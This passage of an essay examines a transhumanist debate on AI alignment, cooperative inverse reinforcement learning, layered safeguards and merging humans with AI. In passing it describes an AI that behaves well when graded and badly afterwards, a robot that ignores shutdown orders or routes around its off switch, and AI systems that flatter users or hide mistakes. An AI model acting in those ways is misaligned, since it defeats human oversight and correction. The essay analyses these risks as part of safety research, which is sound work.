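Here she seems to use "alignment" to mean agreement. The four of them have disagreed about AI since the 1990s, but none has tried to kill the others. Alignment researchers would welcome a superintelligence that argued with people for thirty years and did them no serious harm. Her example shows that two minds can differ widely and still be safe for each other, which is nearly the opposite of what she needs to show.

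A better argument, close to hers, is that if four friends cannot agree on what is good, an AI that does exactly what one of them wants may do something the other three hate. A company or government could also use an obedient AI against everyone else. Better training methods would not solve this serious problem of who controls AI, but it would still matter whether the AI obeyed anyone at all.

People who disagree also live together safely because none of them has overwhelming power. Nobody at the discussion could overpower the other three, let alone the police. A superintelligence might be able to, and a difference in aims that was tolerable among friends could then become dangerous.

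In arguing for "approximate safety", Sandberg accepted some of the disorder that Vita-More describes. He argued that messy systems with unclear, changeable goals resemble human brains, and that nobody will prove them perfectly safe. Several imperfect safeguards, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, might still catch most failures. If each of five safeguards missed one dangerous action in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in 100,000 would get through all five.

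The weak point is the assumption that the mistakes are unrelated. An AI that has learned to tell when someone is grading it could pass all five safeguards and behave badly afterwards. Sandberg granted that the layers would fail eventually, and he saw the practical question as whether people could build enough of them. He placed AI somewhere between computer viruses, which antivirus firms and friendly hackers keep in check without central control, and nuclear weapons, which governments have to control from the top. Yudkowsky wanted far more than approximate safety, because people might not survive the first failure of a system much cleverer than they are.

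### Adaptive and cooperative alignment

On her website, Vita-More favours alignment that is "adaptive, cooperative, and open-ended", which is hard to reconcile with her claim that alignment will never happen. She could resolve this by saying that people will never reach complete and final agreement with an AI but can keep correcting it. That position would be close to Sandberg's, and she would need to explain how people would correct the AI.

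The Human+ AI Project names three approaches for a second discussion: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, bidirectional alignment and "bounded-range optimization". Vita-More, More and Voss were to take part, along with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the writer Gregory Stock and others. The announcement gives no date and does not define the approaches. The discussion had apparently not taken place by early December 2026.

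*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot get the same score, which depends on the person's preferences, but only the person knows those preferences. The robot starts with a range of guesses about them and revises those guesses by watching the person act, so it never has a fixed goal such as making paperclips.

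In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot at first treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples, and the robot assumes she will make what she would make if she were alone.

- **She makes two staples.** The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. The total is 92 staples at 0.51 each, or 46.92.
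- **She makes one of each.** The robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each. The total is 51 paperclips at 0.49 and 51 staples at 0.51, or 51.

She loses 0.02 on her own turn by making one of each, but gains about 4 overall because her choice teaches the robot more about what she wants. Anything the robot learns about her preferences helps it score, so it has a reason to pay attention and should accept correction.

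That reason can disappear if the programmers make a mistake. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagined a robot choosing between a safe action worth 1 to a person and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a preference only she knows. In one case in ten, the programmers have mistakenly written a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot values the disaster at +54. It then takes the risky action even if the person orders it to shut down. The robot is faulty and the risky action disastrous in 5% of cases, which lowers her average score by 2.5 points, more than she could ever win. Separate code that forces the robot to obey a shutdown order makes the game worth 0.9 to her, but only if the robot cannot find a way around the off switch.

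Later researchers have mostly worked on making the game practical. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the person acts rationally. Earlier experiments used about ten possible goals or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with roughly 10^400. A larger range of goals is likelier to include the right one, but a mistake like Carey's could still mislead the robot about all of them.

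Even a correctly programmed robot can be hard to redirect. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. The shape the person wants needs her next block at the side, while the other shape allows it at the side or on top. Suppose the robot starts out 30% confident in the right shape. When she puts a block at the side, its confidence rises only to 46%, because that move fits both shapes, and it goes on to build the wrong one. Putting a block on top would not help her either. Lazarski and Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that she chooses her moves to teach it, so it treats the side block as a deliberate signal. They prove that this works for games in which one move can identify the goal, but most other games still cannot be solved exactly.

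*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, uses "bidirectional alignment" to mean both making AI produce the results people intend and helping people and societies adjust how they think and behave as they adapt to AI. The second part is close to Vita-More's "cognitive co-evolution", and it could make AI safer where human error is the weak point. A doctor who knows what kinds of mistakes a diagnostic system makes will catch more of them. But training the doctor doesn't change the system's aims, and it would offer little protection against an AI that was good at hiding its mistakes.

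Mindplex's account of the January event includes a more political idea of treating alignment as a two-sided relationship, in which people make concessions to AIs instead of forcing them to obey. Concessions make sense with a partner that wants something people can give and keeps its bargains. People would need to know a good deal about an AI's aims to tell whether it was such a partner.

"Bounded-range optimization", which is not an established term in alignment research, may mean having an AI keep some quantity within limits, as a thermostat does, instead of maximizing it. More raised a similar possibility in January when, according to Stellar Moments, he asked why AIs would not settle for a result that was good enough. An AI told to make between 90 and 100 paperclips would not need a planet's worth of steel. But it might keep building cameras, counting machines and defences against theft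 to make the number more certain. The limits would also have to apply to the resources it used and the degree of certainty it aimed for.

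## Merging with machines as an answer to advanced AI

If nobody can be sure of controlling a superintelligence, people might try to become more capable themselves. Mindplex's account of the January discussion describes enhancing human brains or merging with AI as a possible safer path if alignment fails. Vita-More's own version is "cognitive co-evolution", a term from her December 2025 invitation.

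Whether merging with machines would make anyone safer depends on what it involves. It can mean using AI tools every day, putting a device in the brain, or running a mind as software. Vita-More has spoken hopefully about all three, but they would help people keep up with AI to very different degrees.

### Tools, implants and uploads

Vita-More's fullest recent account of merging with AI treats it as a matter of using tools. She gave it in a talk on the "human-AI merge" at an online colloquium, eight days before she sent the invitation. Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2026) published a summary drafted by the AI model Claude and edited by Giulio Prisco, a writer who has known her since the Extropians list. In her scheme, people adapt by learning where AI systems succeed and fail, how to prompt them and how to question their answers. They discern by separating useful information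 from the fear and outrage that algorithms amplify, and they adopt AI by deciding deliberately where to use it. She contrasted students at the University of Southern California who used AI fluently as a thinking tool with others who refused it on principle, and she thought those who refused would be badly prepared for the world they were entering.

None of this requires surgery, and it is closer to a course in using AI well than to Vita-More's old design, Primo Posthuman. She did connect the two, describing Primo Posthuman as a design in which biology and intelligent tools evolve together.

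Vita-More discusses implants in the talks she offers through Digital University, a Polish speakers' agency. One is about where technology ends and the human begins once devices become working parts of the body. Her examples are prosthetics that give a sense of touch, neural interfaces, and microscopic motors that operate inside or beside living cells, and she notes that these are at different stages of development. Another talk is about what people should delegate to AI and what they should strengthen in themselves. That question is easier to answer for a tool outside the body than for an implant, because the tool's users can at least see when they are delegating.

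She is most patient about uploading. Ross Dawson asked her what might lead towards it in *Natasha Vita-More on transhumanism, brain health, increasing neuroplasticity, and beneficial AGI* (2024), an episode of his podcast. She began with magnetic stimulation for severe depression, which she likened to reprogramming the brain. But stimulation changes how part of a brain behaves without recording anything in it, so it is hardly a step towards copying a mind. She then said that uploading was "not possible yet today" and that people should meanwhile keep their brains healthy. In May 2026 she discussed the subject again with Prisco, in *Turing Church podcast*. According to his summary, she expects people to exist across several substrates, but wants to upgrade her body rather than leave it behind.

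Gradual replacement might suit that wish better than a scan. Tiny machines would enter the brain, learn how one neuron behaves, take over its work and move on to the next, until the whole brain was artificial. The person could stay awake throughout, and the process would not create a second copy. But like Primo, the method needs nanotechnology that does not exist yet. Vita-More told Prisco that AI was now solving mathematical problems that had once stalled work on molecular machines, so she has some reason to hope the wait will be shorter than it looked in 2010.

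### Would merging make AI safer?

One argument for merging is that it would help people keep pace with AI. Much of the danger in a superintelligence comes from its ability to outthink everyone who might stop it, and smarter people would be better at noticing a deceptive plan or finding the mistake in a safety test. The other argument is that if the most capable minds had developed from human minds, they would start with human affections and loyalties, which nobody knows how to put reliably into a machine.

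Everyday use of AI helps people keep pace with it a little but does nothing about values. Suppose an engineer can properly check ten decisions an hour. She can check every decision of an AI that makes ten an hour, but only one in a hundred if it makes a thousand. Vita-More's training in discernment might usefully raise her rate to twenty, but it would not close a gap that widens each time the AI gets faster.

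AI tools may also weaken the judgement that she wants people to apply when using them. In January, according to Stellar Moments, More complained that AI systems had come to flatter users and gather support for whatever they already believe. Sandberg's remedy was to instruct the systems not to flatter. Gregory Stock, author of *Generation AI*, told Prisco that people would probably soon be unable to write or organise their time without AI help. Someone that dependent on AI has certainly merged with it in the everyday sense, but has less to contribute than before.

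A brain implant could speed up the exchange between a person and an AI, but joining the two would not give them the same aims. Yudkowsky has jokingly compared merging with AI to merging with a toaster oven. A fast link would deliver an AI's bad advice as quickly as its good advice, and the user might be slower to doubt advice that felt like her own thought than advice she read on a screen. An AI with harmful aims would also gain a way to affect her perception. People would therefore have to make the AI safe before connecting it to anyone's brain, and doing so would already solve most of the problem that merging was supposed to solve.

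The human part of a merged mind might also stop mattering. In March 2026, Prisco described using two AI models for mathematical explorations. They managed the simple cases but needed his help with harder ones, and he concluded that a human and an AI together were, at that moment, the best worker in the field. Chess went through a similar period in the 2000s, when a good player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but the programs kept improving until the human partner's changes mostly made the moves worse. If the machine half of a merged mind did nearly all the thinking, and did it better, each human veto would make the result worse, and a rival who gave up vetoing would get ahead.

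Prisco expects the organic component to disappear, and he is content with the idea that in a few centuries "humanity" might mean the same thing as "artificial intelligence". Vita-More wants to keep and improve the body, so she would need to explain why people who kept a slow biological part would not lose out to those who dropped it. Another list member raised a similar question in 1998, and she did not answer it.

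### Yudkowsky's paranoid uploads

Yudkowsky is sceptical of merging, but he told the January discussion that he had "some hope" for making people smarter. "A lot of humans start out friendly," he said, according to Stellar Moments. He argued that people could tell whether they had made such a person cleverer, whereas teaching a weak AI to say the right things does not reveal whose side it will be on once it is far more intelligent. He was also open to uploads. He suggested that a hundred "extremely paranoid" ones could modify one member of the group, watch what changed, and continue in careful steps until they either became superintelligent or learned enough to solve alignment.

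Sandberg has long worked on whole-brain emulation, and in 2008 he and Bostrom published a technical roadmap for it. In January he presented it as an alternative path to superintelligence that is slow, messy and requires a lot of computing power, but is becoming more feasible as AI drives down the cost of data centres. An emulation would keep a person's quirks and attachments, at least at first.

An upload's behaviour may get worse over time. People often behave worse when they gain power over others, and an upload could gain more power than any politician has had by running a thousand copies of itself. The ninety-nine watchers would need firm control over copying and speed, which AI developers would also have to control in a dangerous AI. They could also all miss the same warning sign if the organisers had picked them for the same kind of paranoia. Still, they would be starting with a kind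 of mind that people have long experience of judging, which is a real advantage over starting with a new kind.

At the Terasem colloquium, the philosopher David Pearce raised a different doubt, about whether an emulation would be conscious. People experience one unified scene, although their brains consist of some 86 billion separate neurons, and he argued that no known mechanism would let an ordinary digital computer produce that unity. An emulation would then be a "micro-experiential zombie", with no conscious subject to enjoy the longer life. Terasem's summary adds that Pearce thinks the unity may depend on quantum effects in the brain, though he admits this is a conjecture. If he is right, uploading would be a disaster for the person who tried it, but an unconscious copy that reproduced a kind person's behaviour could still help to solve alignment.

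Yudkowsky and Vita-More are both interested in human enhancement, but they differ on its form and timing. Yudkowsky has hope for changes to the human mind itself, such as better memory or quicker reasoning. The everyday merge Vita-More describes adds a separate AI system with its own training and perhaps its own preferences. She said in January that the ability to express preferences might be enough for an AI to deserve moral consideration. A person joined to such an AI would have to negotiate with it. Yudkowsky wants AI development to stop, which would leave time for enhancement to come first, while Vita-More wants people to change as AI advances.

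### Implants and emulations against the pace of AI

AI is advancing much faster than either of the bodily kinds of merging. In November 2026 METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The futurist David Orban had told the Terasem colloquium that the doubling time was already about 42 days, which would mean a four-hundredfold increase each year. The growth METR later reported is much slower, but still very fast by the standards of medicine.

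Implants mostly restore lost abilities. In 2024, researchers in an American trial called BrainGate2 reported on a man whose motor neurone disease had made his speech unintelligible. With 256 electrodes in his brain, he could converse at about 32 words a minute, and the system got about 97% of the words right. This was a great gain for him, but people ordinarily talk at about 150 words a minute, so a healthy person would be better off speaking. The closest thing to a memory upgrade is a 2018 experiment in which Robert Hampson and colleagues played patterns of activity back into the hippocampus of epilepsy patients and improved their recall by about a third. The result is promising, but these patients already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and the technique is far from adding an extra layer of cortex.

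Emulation is further behind. The largest brain completely mapped by the end of 2025 was a fruit fly's, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The FlyWire project published that map in 2024. Biologists had mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. Going from worm to fly took 38 years, or about nine doublings in the number of neurons, and a human brain is another nineteen doublings away. At that pace, mapping a human brain would take about 80 years. If brain mapping sped up to match METR's figure for AI, it would take a little under six years, during which AI would also go through nineteen doublings. Two maps are too few for a reliable forecast, but the range gives some idea of how much brain mapping would have to accelerate.

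Uploading would also require turning a map of the brain into a working brain. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's wiring into a computer model that treats every neuron as the same simple kind of unit. It correctly predicted many of the cells involved when a fly tastes sugar and extends its mouthparts to feed, but it cannot learn and leaves out hormones and changes of mood. Prisco told Vita-More about a newer project that connected a fly's wiring to a simulated body, which he thought might be a precursor to uploading. However, much of a simulated fly's walking can come from the software that moves its legs. A better test would be whether altering one part of the model changes its behaviour as the same injury would change a living fly's.

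Prisco answers the timing problem by arguing that AI itself will speed everything up. He calls it a "framework technology" that could finally advance nanotechnology, life extension and uploading. Max More told Prisco the same month that his own views had become more cautious. He doubted that current kinds of AI would lead to superintelligence or solve ageing soon, and he expected regulation and culture to slow adoption.

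If More is right, there may be time for implants and emulation to improve. If Prisco is right, the outcome depends largely on the type of AI used. Software that only traces neurons through images could speed up brain mapping without endangering anyone, and Yudkowsky's proposed halt could allow it. An AI able to design a working upload from scratch would probably already be capable enough to worry him, so the enhancement would arrive after the danger it was meant to prevent. For the next few years, the only form of merging that can keep pace with AI is the everyday use of tools, which does the least to ensure that human values prevail.

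### People who decline

Vita-More told the Terasem colloquium that refusing to engage with AI does not protect anyone. She also holds that morphological freedom means nobody may be forced to enhance. The two views are consistent if the first is advice, since a person can warn someone that refusing will harm them and still respect the refusal. But they conflict if merging is a safety measure, because one person's refusal might then put others at risk.

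Whether merging could remain voluntary depends largely on how many people would have to do it. If a few thousand enhanced people could monitor AI for everyone, the rest could decline, though they would have little means of judging how well the few were doing it or what else they were doing. But if each person needed an implant to resist manipulation by AI systems, governments would have a strong motive to require one, as many already require vaccinations for school. On the FUTURES Podcast, More gave the example of a government forcing upgrades to make taxpayers more productive, which is easy to oppose. An order meant to prevent extinction would be much harder to oppose, and the right, as Vita-More states it, has no exception for emergencies.

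More's comparison with the Amish is less reassuring than it sounds. The Amish have kept their way of life partly because a far more powerful society accommodated it. In 1972, for instance, the US Supreme Court excused Amish children from compulsory high school. Unenhanced people would need similar concessions from enhanced people and would have less and less to offer in return. Vita-More has argued that the rights of humans, transhumans, posthumans and other sentient beings should develop as fast as technology does. For people who decline enhancement, those rights would have to include protections such as contracts they can read without an implant and enough time to object before a decision takes effect.

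People who accept an implant can lose their freedom to choose later. More than 350 blind people received retinal implants made by Second Sight, an American company that stopped supporting the devices when it ran short of money around 2020. Some users were left with a failing device in the eye and nobody to repair it. If an implant linked its owner to an AI, the maker could also send an update that changed how the AI advised her. A right to refuse enhancement would be of little use to her unless she could refuse the update and keep the old version working.
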